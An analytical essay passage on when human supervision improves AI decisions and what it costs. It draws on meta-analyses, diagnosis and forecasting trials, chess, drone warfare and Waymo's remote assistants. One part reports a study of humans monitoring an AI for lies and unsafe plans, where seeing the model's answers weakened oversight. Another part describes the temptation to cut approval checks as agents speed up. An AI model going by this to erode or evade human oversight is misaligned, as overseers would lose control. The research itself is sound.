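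Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, has since discussed company demonstrations in which an agent works on a long real-world task and the experimenter describes the result. They complain that many of these reports leave out the cost, but they think it is a mistake to dismiss them all as hype. This fits their original distinction, because a test of what an agent gets done in the world, and at what cost, comes closer to measuring power than an exam does.

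### Opponents who hide

Enemies, unlike weather and cells, try to deceive. In 1944 British planners persuaded German commanders to expect the Allied invasion at the Pas-de-Calais instead of in Normandy. In *Military Deception*, RAND Corporation researchers Geist and Blumenthal (2019) argue that AI will make such tricks more systematic. They expect "fog of war machines", software that plans decoys, fake radio traffic and misleading arrangements of real equipment. American officers, by contrast, have predicted since the 1990s that sensors and computers would soon show them everything that matters on a battlefield. Opinio Juris' *Law of Armed Conflict Implications of AI-Induced Fog of War* (2026) reports that deception tools are developing rapidly. Some forge voices and messages to deceive people, while others produce false radar, heat and sound signatures to deceive machines.

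Geist extended the argument in a 2023 book, *Deterrence Under Uncertainty*, on whether AI could find all the submarines and mobile missile launchers in a rival's nuclear force. Lin (2025), in a review with the same title, explains why Geist thinks more data won't be enough. Some of the data will be false. To decide which reports to ignore, an analyst needs a theory about which sources are unreliable, and any data that might support the theory could also be false.

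The amount of computation is a separate obstacle. If two satellite images taken an hour apart each show ten identical trucks, there are 3.6 million ways to match the trucks in one image with those in the other. With twenty trucks there are 2.4 billion billion, and checking them all at a billion per second would take 77 years. There are methods that find the best match between two images without checking every possibility, but for many images from many sensors, no known method is fast in every case. Each extra sensor rules out some wrong answers but also makes the calculation bigger.

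Lin gives two reasons why the task may not be hopeless. The mathematics describes the worst case, which a commander may never face. An approximate answer may also be good enough, and it often takes far less computing, provided that the assumptions behind it are right. An opponent will try to break those assumptions, so approximation helps more in a search for a shipwreck than in a search for a submarine whose crew is hiding.

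A navy hiding its submarines also has an advantage because it knows them and can test its decoys in simulations, while the searcher has to guess what it faces. Insight Turkey's *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, another review of the book, adds that the techniques that might find a submarine are also the most powerful tools for defeating the search.

All this suggests low returns to intelligence for the searcher, but not in general, because a cleverer hider gains what the searcher loses. The hider isn't certain to win, either. Lin cites Rose Gottemoeller, a former American arms-control negotiator, who fears that ubiquitous sensors and better analysis of their data could expose even submarines and mobile missiles. Outsiders will find it hard to tell who is right, since a state that had located its rival's submarines would have strong reasons to keep that secret.

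### Would a supervisor relax these limits?

The limits on what intelligence can do are good reasons not to overrate it, but they mostly don't show that a highly intelligent AI needs human supervision, because they affect people as much as machines. For example, small errors in a weather model's starting data grow at the same rate, λ, whether or not a person approves the forecast.

A human supervisor can't make cells divide faster either, or know the results of experiments that nobody has done. Waiting a day for her approval makes a six-month experiment only about half a percent longer, but the short delay doesn't show that her approval is worth having.

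A human at the controls may help an AI resist deception. Geist and Blumenthal warn that wrong assumptions produce wrong conclusions "even in the hands of human-machine teams or superintelligent AI", but a person and a program may make different mistakes. A pattern painted on a truck to confuse image-recognition software may look ridiculous to a sentry. Suppose a trick fools the software and the sentry one time in five each. If their mistakes are unrelated, it fools both only one time in 25. But if the sentry sees only the software's map, whatever fools the software will usually fool the sentry too.

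Human supervisors can help most with the limits that other people impose. A hospital may accept an AI's prescription only with a doctor's signature, and a company may give an agent access to its accounts only if an employee is watching. In both cases, the supervisor makes the operation more effective even if she never changes a decision, because without her the AI would not be allowed to act. That benefit would disappear if the hospital or company dropped its rule.

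## When does a human check improve a machine's decisions?

A supervisor who changes a machine's decisions improves them only if she corrects more mistakes than she introduces. How selective she has to be depends on the machine's accuracy.

Suppose a machine answers yes-or-no questions and is right 95 percent of the time. The person who checks it is right 80 percent of the time when she works alone. Their mistakes are independent, meaning that a question which fools one of them is no more likely than any other to fool the other. Out of 1,000 questions, they would get these results:

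| | Person right | Person wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Machine right | 760 | 190 |
| Machine wrong | 40 | 10 |

A person and a machine disagree on 230 of 1,000 questions, and the machine is right on 190 of those, or 83 percent. If the person overrides the machine every time they disagree, replacing its answer with her own, she corrects 40 mistakes and introduces 190. Accuracy falls from 95 percent to 80 percent, which is her accuracy without the machine.

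She can do better by overriding only when she feels sure. Overriding would correct a mistake in 40 cases and introduce one in 190, so to improve accuracy she must override in the 40 at more than 190/40 = 4.75 times the rate she does in the 190. If she overrides in 60 percent of the 40 cases and 10 percent of the 190, she corrects 24 mistakes and introduces 19, and accuracy rises to 95.5 percent.

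If the company buys a machine that is right 99 percent of the time, she has 8 chances to correct a mistake and 198 to introduce one, so the required ratio is about 25. With the same skill and habits as before, she corrects about 5 mistakes and introduces about 20, so her checks now do more harm than good.

These ratios cover only the cases where the supervisor and the machine disagree. A manager is more likely to measure the share of all the machine's mistakes that the supervisor catches and the share of all its correct answers that she wrongly changes. For her checks to improve the results, the share of mistakes she catches must be more than 19 times the share of correct answers she wrongly changes if the machine is right 95 percent of the time, and more than 99 times if it is right 99 percent of the time.

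The required ratio is higher still if the supervisor and the machine tend to be wrong on the same hard questions. If both are wrong on 30 questions in 1,000 instead of 10, the supervisor of the 95 percent machine has only 20 mistakes to correct and 170 correct answers to spoil, and the required ratio rises from 4.75 to 8.5. A supervisor reaches this ratio most easily when she has information the machine lacks and is aware that she has it. A nurse who has just seen a sensor fall off a patient's chest can safely ignore an alarm that his heart has stopped, however good the alarm's record is.

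### When one mistake is worse than another

So far every mistake has counted the same. Now suppose that the 95 percent machine proposes actions, that half of all cases call for action, and that the supervisor can only veto. In 1,000 cases, the machine proposes 475 good actions and 25 bad ones. If the supervisor vetoes every proposal she disagrees with, she blocks 20 of the bad actions and 95 of the good ones.

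That is worthwhile if a bad action does more than 4.75 times as much harm as blocking a good one. If a bad action does k times as much harm, the ratio she has to beat falls from 4.75 to 4.75/k. When k is 10, the ratio is below one, so she does more good than harm even if she vetoes every proposal she dislikes. With the 99 percent machine and the same k, the ratio is about 2.5, and she has to be selective again.

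This is the sound case for giving a person a veto over irreversible acts. If a surgeon wrongly vetoes an amputation, the patient can usually have it tomorrow, but nobody can undo a mistaken amputation. In such cases k may be in the hundreds, enough to justify a fairly error-prone supervisor over a very accurate machine. But the argument holds only when waiting does little harm. For a gun defending a warship, holding fire against a real missile can be as irreversible as shooting down an airliner, so a veto has no such advantage.

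### What experiments have found

Real supervisors could be much more or much less selective than the one in the example. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023 that measured the performance of people alone, an AI alone and the two together. The paper expresses the 370 comparisons from these experiments as g, the difference between two average scores divided by how much individual scores typically vary. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

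On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two alone (g = -0.23). The experiments therefore did not show average complementarity, where a person and a machine together do better than either alone. The combination did beat both when people were stronger than the AI (g = 0.46), but when the AI was stronger, adding a person made the results worse (g = -0.54). In more than 95 percent of the systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so these results are largely about people who could override the AI.

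Vaccaro and her co-authors illustrate the pattern with two tasks from a single study, which used the same interface, the same participant pool and an equally accurate AI for both. The last column below gives the calculated score of a perfect referee who chooses the right answer whenever the human or the AI has it, assuming their mistakes are independent.

| Accuracy | AI alone | People alone | Together | Perfect referee |
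|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% | 88% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% | 95% |

In the bird task, people achieved most of the available gain. In the review task, they were less accurate than if they had accepted every answer the AI gave. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves. The figures fit that explanation, which implies that people may struggle to supervise machines that are better than they are at a task.

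These experiments mostly used older, narrower AI and took place in laboratories, where people were often new to the system. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the same 74 papers in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*. They found that the typical participant had one session, no practice and about 30 cases, and never learned which answers had been right. Nobody could tell when to trust a machine under those conditions. Only ten papers included any feedback on outcomes. Results leaned positive in those papers (g = 0.12) and negative in the ones without feedback (g = -0.17), but neither figure is clearly different from zero.

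The gap was wider where the AI explained its answers. With explanations and feedback, g was 0.3, again not clearly above zero, and with explanations but no feedback it was -0.31. An explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing, and feedback gives people a way to discover the error. No experiment in the set had assigned feedback at random, so the studies that offered it may have differed from the rest in other ways. Many supervisors also get feedback late or not at all. A radiologist may wait years to learn that she missed a tumour, and a recruiter never learns how the people she rejected would have done in the job.

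Better AI has not removed the problem. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, the kind that writes text or makes images, using AI agents to find and read the studies. By late October 2026 they had collected 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people with AI again did worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (g = -0.35).

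Neither average shows that human checks are useless. The benchmark is demanding because it uses whichever party turned out to be better, which a manager may not know in advance. The AI agents may also have misread some papers, and the human authors checked only 30 at each stage. But the two averages are in the same direction, even though they come from sets of studies that have almost no overlap and cover different kinds of AI.

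*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) provides the best recent evidence for the other side. It analysed 667 people who answered questions on maths, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in conversation with an AI model. People alone got 55.5 percent right, OpenAI's GPT-4o alone got 71 percent, and people talking to GPT-4o did better than either. Even Llama-3.1-8B, which got only 39 percent right alone, raised people's accuracy by about 16 percentage points, and people improved on questions that the AI could not solve alone.

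Riedl and Weidmann then applied the same method to older data on 1,621 people who had received an AI's recommendation and its reasons but could not reply. These people did better than people without the advice only on questions the AI got right, and did worse on every question it got wrong. A supervisor who can question a machine may therefore be much more useful than one who can only accept or reject its answer. People who were better at inferring what the AI knew also gained more from it, though they were no better at solving problems alone.

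This result may not fully carry over to current systems, because GPT-4o dates from 2024 and its lead over the participants was modest. A conversation also gives the model more than one attempt, so a program that asked it to check its work might have produced some of the gain.

### Doctors

In an experiment published in 2023, Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues showed the same chest X-rays to many radiologists, who are better supervisors than people recruited online. They varied whether the radiologists saw an AI's estimates of disease and, separately, whether they saw the patient's clinical history, which the AI did not have. The history improved diagnoses. The AI's estimates did not on average, although the AI was more accurate than most of the radiologists. The estimates helped when they were confident and hurt when they were uncertain.

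Agarwal and colleagues traced this to two errors. The radiologists gave the AI's estimates too little weight compared with their own opinions, and they treated those estimates as independent evidence, even though both were based on the same X-ray. If a faint shadow suggests pneumonia to the radiologist and also raises the AI's estimate, she counts the same evidence twice.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) shows that when a person double counts in this way, and she and the AI have most of their evidence in common, showing her the AI's advice is never the best arrangement. As the AI improves, the best choice switches straight from the person alone to the AI alone. Agarwal and colleagues similarly concluded that unless radiologists stop making these errors, a hospital should give most cases either to a radiologist or to the AI, and few to a radiologist who is using the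 AI. The clinical history complicates this, because it gave radiologists an advantage by telling them things the AI didn't know. A hospital could keep that advantage by giving the history to the AI, if the AI could read it.

Trials with language models have had mixed results. In a 2024 trial, Ethan Goh and colleagues gave 50 doctors written cases to diagnose. Doctors with access to GPT-4 scored a median of 76 percent, and those with only their usual resources scored 74. GPT-4 by itself scored 16 points above the doctors who didn't have it, so most of its advantage disappeared when a doctor used it. In a second trial, published in 2025, 92 doctors decided how to manage patients' care. GPT-4 raised their scores by about 6.5 points, to roughly the level of GPT-4 alone, so the doctors made no measurable improvement on the machine's decisions.

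The machines have since moved further ahead. In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system that coordinates language models to diagnose a patient step by step. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) describes the system, which asks questions, orders tests and revises its diagnosis as answers arrive. Doctors in the comparison worked through simulated cases in the same way. On 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, MAI-DxO was right 83 percent of the time, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Doctors were right 36 percent of the time with textbooks and online references and 22 percent without them. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80 percent and doctors scored 47 percent.

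Accurate diagnosis did not require ordering every possible test. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), an earlier paper on the same benchmark, reported that OpenAI's o3 model scored 78.6 percent at an estimated cost of $7,850, while MAI-DxO scored 79.9 percent for $2,397.

If the doctors' mistakes were independent of the machine's, the required ratio for overriding would be about 9 on the difficult cases and 4.5 on the emergency ones. The true ratios are probably higher, because doctors and machines both tend to misdiagnose rare diseases. However, these doctors are generalists working alone, and a hospital would send many such patients to a specialist. The scores also compare doctors with the machine and don't measure how well a doctor would do while supervising it.

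Microsoft plans a study at a Boston hospital in which patients will talk to MAI-DxO while doctors assess them independently. With two opinions on every patient, researchers can fill in a table like the one at the start of this section and count how many of the machine's mistakes a doctor could have corrected. That could answer part of the question before any doctor has to overrule the machine.

### Chess players with engines

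Computers overtook people at chess long ago, so there is a record of how people have played with their help since. In 1998, a year after losing to IBM's Deep Blue, Garry Kasparov drew 3–3 with Veselin Topalov in a match where each player had a computer beside him. Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a few weeks earlier, so the computers seem to have cancelled most of his advantage.

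For some years, people and engines together were stronger at chess than either alone. The best-known example is a 2005 online tournament that allowed any mixture of players and programs. Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won it using several engines on ordinary computers, beating grandmasters who also had engines. On their own, they could not have found better moves than a grandmaster, and Kasparov credited their method of working. They steered the engines towards the lines most worth examining and compared the results, but left most of the chess to the programs.

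The advantage faded as the engines improved. Kevin Kelly wrote that human-engine teams won 53 games in a 2014 tournament and engines alone won 42, although the totals are hard to interpret without knowing how many games each side played. Top correspondence chess players may now consult engines for days over a single move, but nearly all their games end in draws, and they hardly ever find a win that the opponent's engine has missed. A human supervisor therefore has very little to correct. The draws don't prove that people contribute nothing, because chess is probably a draw with good play on both sides, and in that case even a perfect supervisor could not win.

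Chess may be a poor guide to how long people will remain useful elsewhere. A chess engine has all the relevant information about the position, so a grandmaster has none to add. In a hospital, a nurse may still have useful information that the machine lacks, such as that a sensor has fallen off, even after the machine has become better at reasoning from such information.

### Averaging instead of overriding

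In most of these experiments, the person made the final decision. An alternative is to collect the person's and the machine's opinions separately and combine them by a fixed rule. Berger and colleagues write that this statistical combination has a well-documented record of outperforming both the person and the machine. That is surprising, because the two often do badly when they work together.

Part of the explanation is that people make different mistakes once they have seen the machine's answer. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on tasks such as spotting lies by an AI and dangerous steps in its plans. When people worked alone, a majority vote of three was right on 36.7 percent of the questions that Anthropic's Sonnet model got wrong. When they first saw three possible answers from Sonnet, with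 reasons, that fell to 20.6 percent. They became more accurate on the questions Sonnet got right, so their overall score barely changed, from 62.5 percent to 61.7. The help had made their judgements more like the model's, an example of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and miss what it has not flagged. On detailed plans that were unsafe, their accuracy fell from 89.7 percent to 81.2, which makes the help a bad trade where a missed danger does far more harm than a false alarm.

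People also make the opposite mistake and reject good advice from a machine. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* suggests that they do this because they want to contribute something, underestimate the machine's accuracy, and trust human opinions more. Their attempts to improve a decision can then make it worse. The article still favors keeping people involved, because removing them would limit performance to what the AI can achieve alone.

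A fixed rule avoids both mistakes by weighting each opinion according to its record. The 95 percent machine is right 19 times for every time it is wrong, and the person is right 4 times for every error. If yes and no were equally likely to begin with, the odds favour the machine by 19 to 4 when they disagree, which is the same 4.75 as before. With no other information, the rule should always side with the machine. But if three such people, with independent mistakes, all disagree with it, their combined odds are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 to 1, which exceed the machine's 19 to 1, so the rule should side with them. Overruling the 99 percent machine takes four such people. The rule should also side with one person over the 95 percent machine on any kind of question where her own record is 99 percent.

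For numerical forecasts the rule can be a weighted average. Suppose a machine's forecasts of a bakery's daily sales are typically out by 5 loaves and the baker's by 10, with unrelated errors and no consistent tendency to guess high or low. Taking the midpoint gives a typical error of 5.6 loaves, which is worse than the machine alone. Giving the machine 80 percent of the weight and the baker 20 reduces it to 4.5, better than either. The baker stops being useful only when her errors are too similar to the machine's. If ρ is the correlation between their errors, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical, she deserves some weight as long as

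ρ < (machine's typical error) / (person's typical error)

Here the right-hand side is 5/10, so she still helps if the correlation is below 0.5. A far weaker forecaster can improve a strong one's forecasts if she gets only a small share of the weight and makes different mistakes. If she had the final say and insisted on her own number, the bakery would lose the machine's advantage.

### Forecasting

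Forecasters of world events already rely on averaging, and their accuracy is easy to score. In a 2024 study, Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues showed the median human forecast to GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2, which improved the models' accuracy by 17 to 28 percent. Averaging the human and machine forecasts was even more accurate, so language models seem to be no better than people at deciding how much weight to give someone else's opinion.

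Those models were much worse than good human forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson 2026) compares a team of ten professionals with a team of the ten best bots on the forecasting site Metaculus. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals led by 20 points per question. Their lead fell to 1.25 points by spring 2026 and to 0.26 by summer, which is far too small to distinguish from luck. Individually, four of the ten professionals still beat every bot.

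The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reached a similar conclusion in July. Superforecasters are people with outstanding records of prediction, and Good Judgment, a company that sells their forecasts, objected to the choice of questions. Its *Not So Fast* argues that questions should come from real decision-makers, and that some of the benchmark's supposed questions about world events, such as whether July would be the warmest on record, are really about standard data series. The company has an obvious interest in the answer, but it has a point, because a machine could be excellent at extending a temperature series and still be mediocre at predicting whether a coalition government will fall.

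Averaging two sides' forecasts helps most when they are equally accurate but make different mistakes. Two equally good forecasters with unrelated errors would reduce their typical error by 29 percent by averaging. If their errors had a correlation of 0.8, the reduction would be only 5 percent. A head-to-head score doesn't measure this correlation, because two teams can tie by making the same forecasts or by making opposite mistakes equally often. The two teams have read much of the same news, so their errors are probably somewhat correlated. Metaculus could measure how much averaging helps by combining the two teams' forecasts and scoring the result.

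Adding more forecasters does not make up for failing to choose good ones. A team of all 274 bots scored 12 points per question below the professionals, while a team of the ten best bots almost tied with them. A company could similarly make its best model's forecasts less accurate by averaging them with forecasts from everyone in the office.

### Giving each case to one party

Dividing the work between people and AI is another way to avoid giving a human the final say. After the 2024 meta-analysis, Vaccaro recommended leaving "some tasks solely for humans, and some tasks solely for AI" in MIT Sloan's *Humans and AI* (2024). Only three of the experiments she pooled had assigned separate parts of a task to people and AI in advance, too few to show whether this worked. In the 2026 successor to the meta-analysis, combinations with some division of labour did better than those without, though the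 studies may also have differed in other ways.

Suppose a machine is right on 95 percent of 1,000 cases, with 99 percent accuracy on the 800 easy ones and 79 percent on the 200 hard ones. If a person who is right on 85 percent of the hard cases decided all of those, and the machine decided the rest, overall accuracy would rise to 96.2 percent. The person would spend time on only a fifth of the cases and could not wrongly overrule the machine on the easy ones. But this works only if someone can identify the hard cases in advance and the person is better at them than the machine.

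Both conditions have been difficult to meet. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) sent people the questions on which GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, reported low confidence. This raised accuracy from 68.9 percent to 69.3 percent. The model was often as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones. People also did worse than the model on a set of questions where it was least confident, getting 28.4 percent right compared with its 37.7 percent. Across the whole test, people were right and the model wrong on only 8.9 percent of questions.

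Shi and colleagues studied a more promising case, because their participants and the AI were about equally accurate. People were right where Sonnet was wrong on 12.7 percent of questions, and Sonnet was right where people were wrong on 15.5 percent. A supervisor would therefore need a ratio of only about 1.2 to improve on Sonnet, and always choosing the correct answer when either had it would have raised accuracy from 65.3 percent to 78. Yet the rules they tested for choosing between the two did not identify who was right well enough to help. On average, the rules did slightly worse than the better party alone, even when the researchers picked the best rule for each set-up with hindsight. Most participants in both studies were recruited online, and it might be easier to route cases to specialists who know their own limits.

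Breast screening offers a more encouraging example. In a Swedish trial of more than 100,000 women, an AI system rated the risk in each mammogram. One radiologist read the low-risk images and two read the high-risk ones, whereas two usually read every image. In results published in 2025, radiologists detected 29 percent more cancers in the AI-supported group, with 44 percent fewer readings. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists to see, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from dividing the work. The trial did not test what the AI would have found alone.

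## What does it cost to keep a human at the controls?

A human supervisor may not be worth having even if she improves a machine's decisions, because she takes time, needs a working connection to the machine and can pay attention to only so much at once. These drawbacks matter far more in some settings than in others. A taxi company may be able to keep people on call for its driverless cars for less than a dollar a ride, while an army that pilots every drone by radio may miss its targets with most of them.

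### Waiting for approval

Suppose an agent has a task with 100 steps. Each step takes 2 seconds, and after each one the agent waits 60 seconds for a person to approve it. The task takes 6,200 seconds, or about an hour and three quarters. Without the approvals it would take 200 seconds.

Making the agent faster barely shortens the task. If the agent works ten times faster, its time falls from 200 seconds to 20, but the approvals still take 6,000, so the total falls by only 3 percent. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, a computer designer who described it in 1967 for machines with many processors. If a fraction f of a job's total time can't be shortened, then speeding up the rest can't make the whole job more than 1/f times faster. Here f is 6,000/6,200, or about 0.97, so even an infinitely fast agent would finish the task only 1.03 times faster.

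Asking for fewer approvals helps much more:

| Seconds for the whole task | Original agent | Agent ten times faster |
|---|---|---|
| Approval after every step | 6,200 | 6,020 |
| Approval after every tenth step | 800 | 620 |
| No approvals | 200 | 20 |

The faster agent cuts the time needed by 3 percent for a company that requires approval of every step, about 22 percent for one that requires it every tenth step, and 90 percent for one that requires no approvals. Companies that supervise least therefore gain the most from each improvement in speed, and the temptation to cut approvals grows as agents get faster.

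The table's total of 800 seconds assumes that the supervisor either can judge ten steps in the minute she used to spend on one, or looks only at the tenth step and ignores the other nine. Neither is much of a problem if the agent can undo its work, because redoing ten steps takes 20 seconds, a third of the time of a single approval. But if the fourth step transfers money to a stranger, a check at the tenth comes too late to stop it. A company that has time for only ten approvals should put them just before the steps that nobody can reverse, where a veto does the most good.

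Letting the agent carry on while the supervisor watches removes the delay, but she can't keep up, so she is only nominally on the loop. In 200 seconds she can examine three of the 100 steps. The faster agent completes the whole task 40 seconds before she finishes examining the first step.

### Jamming

A supervisor also needs a connection to the machine. Both armies in Ukraine jam the radio signals that pilots use to steer small attack drones. Self-steering software raised the share of successful strikes from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent, partly because it keeps working when the signal fails. CSIS also credits the software with making up for pilots' lack of skill. Flying one of these drones by hand used to take extensive practice, but a soldier can learn to use the self-steering kind in half an hour to a day.

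The figures are rough. CSIS also says the software makes a strike three to four times more likely to succeed, but that is right only if about 20 percent of strikes succeeded without it. If only 10 percent did, the improvement would be seven- or eightfold. Ukrainian forces expect the software to bring the drone within a "reasonable radius" of the target rather than to an exact point on it.

The software replaces the pilot but not the person who chooses the target. A pilot needs a radio link until the drone reaches the target, while someone who only approves the target needs it for a few seconds. An army can therefore replace the pilot, keep human approval and lose little to jamming, as long as the drone can detect its target before the signal fails.

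The army loses the chance to cancel an attack. According to CSIS, the software recognises targets from an average of 1 kilometre away in combat, a distance that a drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers in 36 seconds. If the soldiers beside a truck put their hands up in that time and the link is dead, nobody can call the drone off.

Another, low-tech way to keep the pilot is to send commands through a fibre-optic cable, which jamming can't affect. The drone unrolls this thin glass cable behind it as it flies. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) describes how both armies had trouble with self-guiding drones in 2024 and early 2025 and focused on cables instead. In one case, a self-guiding Russian Lancet-3 locked on to an armoured vehicle, then swerved into a pile of debris at the last moment.

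The institute, a Washington think tank, concluded that neither side was using AI drones at scale by June 2025. A Ukrainian manufacturer who had tested self-guiding drones for almost two years called the technology "raw". He said the cameras on small front-line drones could not recognise targets 500 metres away, which is hard to reconcile with CSIS's average of 1 kilometre. The two accounts may describe different companies' products. CSIS also relied on interviews with officials and manufacturers, who have reasons to emphasise the drones that work.

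That assessment is now out of date for at least one type of drone. In *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes*, Rozouvan (2026) reported for the defence publisher Janes that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornets in three months, or about 110 a day. The Hornet is an explosive drone with a range of more than 200 kilometres and software that can detect, follow and attack a target by itself. Most of the strikes used AI guidance and targeting, according to Rozouvan's unnamed defence source. This fits one detail of the sceptical account, because the Ukrainian manufacturer had said that self-guidance normally worked on longer-range drones.

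The number of Hornets shows that Ukrainian commanders find them useful, but not how often they hit or how many of the strikes a person approved. A Russian security source, quoted by the state news agency Tass, said that most Ukrainian drones attacking Russia follow pre-programmed routes but that some of those sent against high-value targets are "still under active control". If that is true, Ukraine is keeping people in control of some of the drones for which a miss would matter most.

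### Ten drones and no operator

Evidence about drones that choose their own targets is much thinner. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) discusses a test that reportedly took place near Chasiv Yar around mid-2024 and became public only in June 2026. Ten drones in a setting called "Terminator mode" cut their communications, searched for targets with onboard software, and killed Russian soldiers without any person choosing or approving the targets.

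The claim comes only from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer. The Ukrainian government hasn't confirmed it and officially says it has no weapons that select and attack targets without people.

If Kokhanovskyy is right, the test shows that such an attack is feasible, but not that the drones did better than they would have with a person choosing the targets. There is no public hit rate and no comparison with similar drones under human control. Ten drones would be too few anyway, since even eight hits would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 45 to 97 percent. A proper comparison would have a person approve the target in half of the flights before the link went dead, and would also count the people the drones should not have hit. Counting them may be difficult, because a drone that has cut its link sends back no video, and Small Wars Journal warns that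 such attacks leave investigators little to examine.

Russia may have done this more often. The Institute for the Study of War described a Russian drone that reportedly selects its own targets and strikes without an operator's approval, and said Russian forces were reportedly launching 30 to 50 of them a day in 2025. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* makes a similar claim about the V2U, a drone that Russia deployed in February 2025 and Ukrainian intelligence called autonomous. At 40 launches a day, Russia would have enough flights for a sound study within a month or two, but it has no obvious reason to publish one.

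### Forty-three cars per person

For taxis, paying people to watch them is a bigger problem than jamming. Putting a safety driver in every car would defeat the purpose of a driverless taxi, and the safety drivers might not supervise very well either. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American car insurers, notes in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that drivers supervising partly automated cars get tired of the monotony, and that many trust the technology too much.

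Waymo, which runs the largest American robotaxi service, has a cheaper arrangement. In February 2026 it had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about 43 cars per assistant. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), the assistants don't watch the cars continuously. When a car's software is uncertain, it sends an assistant a question and does all the driving while it waits for the answer, which it can follow or reject. The signal typically takes 0.15 seconds each way if the assistant is in the United States and 0.25 seconds if the assistant is abroad.

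Waymo's figures imply an upper limit on how much human attention each ride gets. Seventy people on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours of work a week, and the cars were giving more than 400,000 rides a week. Even if the assistants did nothing but answer questions, they could spend an average of at most about 1 minute 46 seconds on each ride, whereas a taxi driver is occupied for the whole ride.

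All seven self-driving companies questioned for *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a 2026 investigation by Senator Edward J. Markey's office, refused to disclose how often their cars ask for help. The staffing figures still give a rough limit. If an answer takes 30 seconds, one assistant working without breaks can handle 120 questions an hour. With all 43 cars on the road, each could then ask a question once every 21 minutes on average.

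The questions also arrive unevenly, which an average doesn't show. In December 2025, a power cut turned off traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo said that so many cars requested confirmation at once that some answers came late, which added to the congestion. The company could have avoided this by employing many more assistants, but they would have had almost nothing to do the rest of the year.

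### Are the cars safe with so little supervision?

The best independent evidence comes from *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an IIHS study of about 50 million miles that Waymo's cars drove without anyone at the wheel from 2021 to 2024. Self-driving companies had to report every scrape, while people often don't report even fairly serious crashes, so the researchers read the description of each incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police. They found 64 driverless Waymo crashes that met this standard.

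Waymo's robotaxis had 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers in the same places and years, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). At the human rate, they would have had about 203 crashes over the same distance. IIHS also found 81 percent fewer crashes with injuries. The reduction in crashes ranged from 76 percent in Phoenix to 35 percent in San Francisco. In Austin, the cars crashed 4 percent more often than people, but they had not driven far there.

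The study shows that a machine can drive more safely than the average person while getting very little human attention. That average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones, so the study doesn't show that a Waymo car is safer than a sober and attentive driver. It also doesn't show how the cars would do without assistants, because they could ask for help. Waymo could estimate how much the assistants add by going through its records and simulating what each car would have done if nobody had answered.

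In January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus that was picking up children and asked a human assistant in Michigan whether the bus had its signals on. The assistant replied "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop signs were still out. Nobody was hurt. This account comes from *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the National Transportation Safety Board, which is investigating the incident and has not determined its cause.

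In the report, the senator asks whether the assistant had an American driving licence and whether a slow connection was to blame. The worry is reasonable in general, since half of Waymo's assistants work overseas and need only a local licence, but this one was in the United States. The senator's other question is harder for Waymo to answer. The company says its cars can reject bad advice, but this car stopped correctly and then followed bad advice.

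The school district has reported several other cases of Waymo cars illegally passing school buses, and the company had recalled 3,067 cars to update their software a month earlier, so we can't conclude from this incident that the car should have been left alone. Five other vehicles passed the same bus that morning, so ordinary drivers don't set a very high standard.

Advice on request helps only if the machine detects that it needs advice, and Waymo's recent trouble on freeways points to this general weakness. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight incidents with closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. Some cars drove into an active construction zone, and one tried to overtake police cars that were deliberately slowing traffic. There were no collisions or injuries. It isn't clear whether any of the cars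 requested help, but a car that mistakes a closed lane for an open one wouldn't detect a need for it.

California barred Waymo from its freeways on 11 November, and the company then stopped all driverless freeway rides. According to *What California regulators want from Waymo* (Nusca, 2026), it is still testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel. Waymo therefore went back to the expensive kind of supervision on the roads its cars could not handle.

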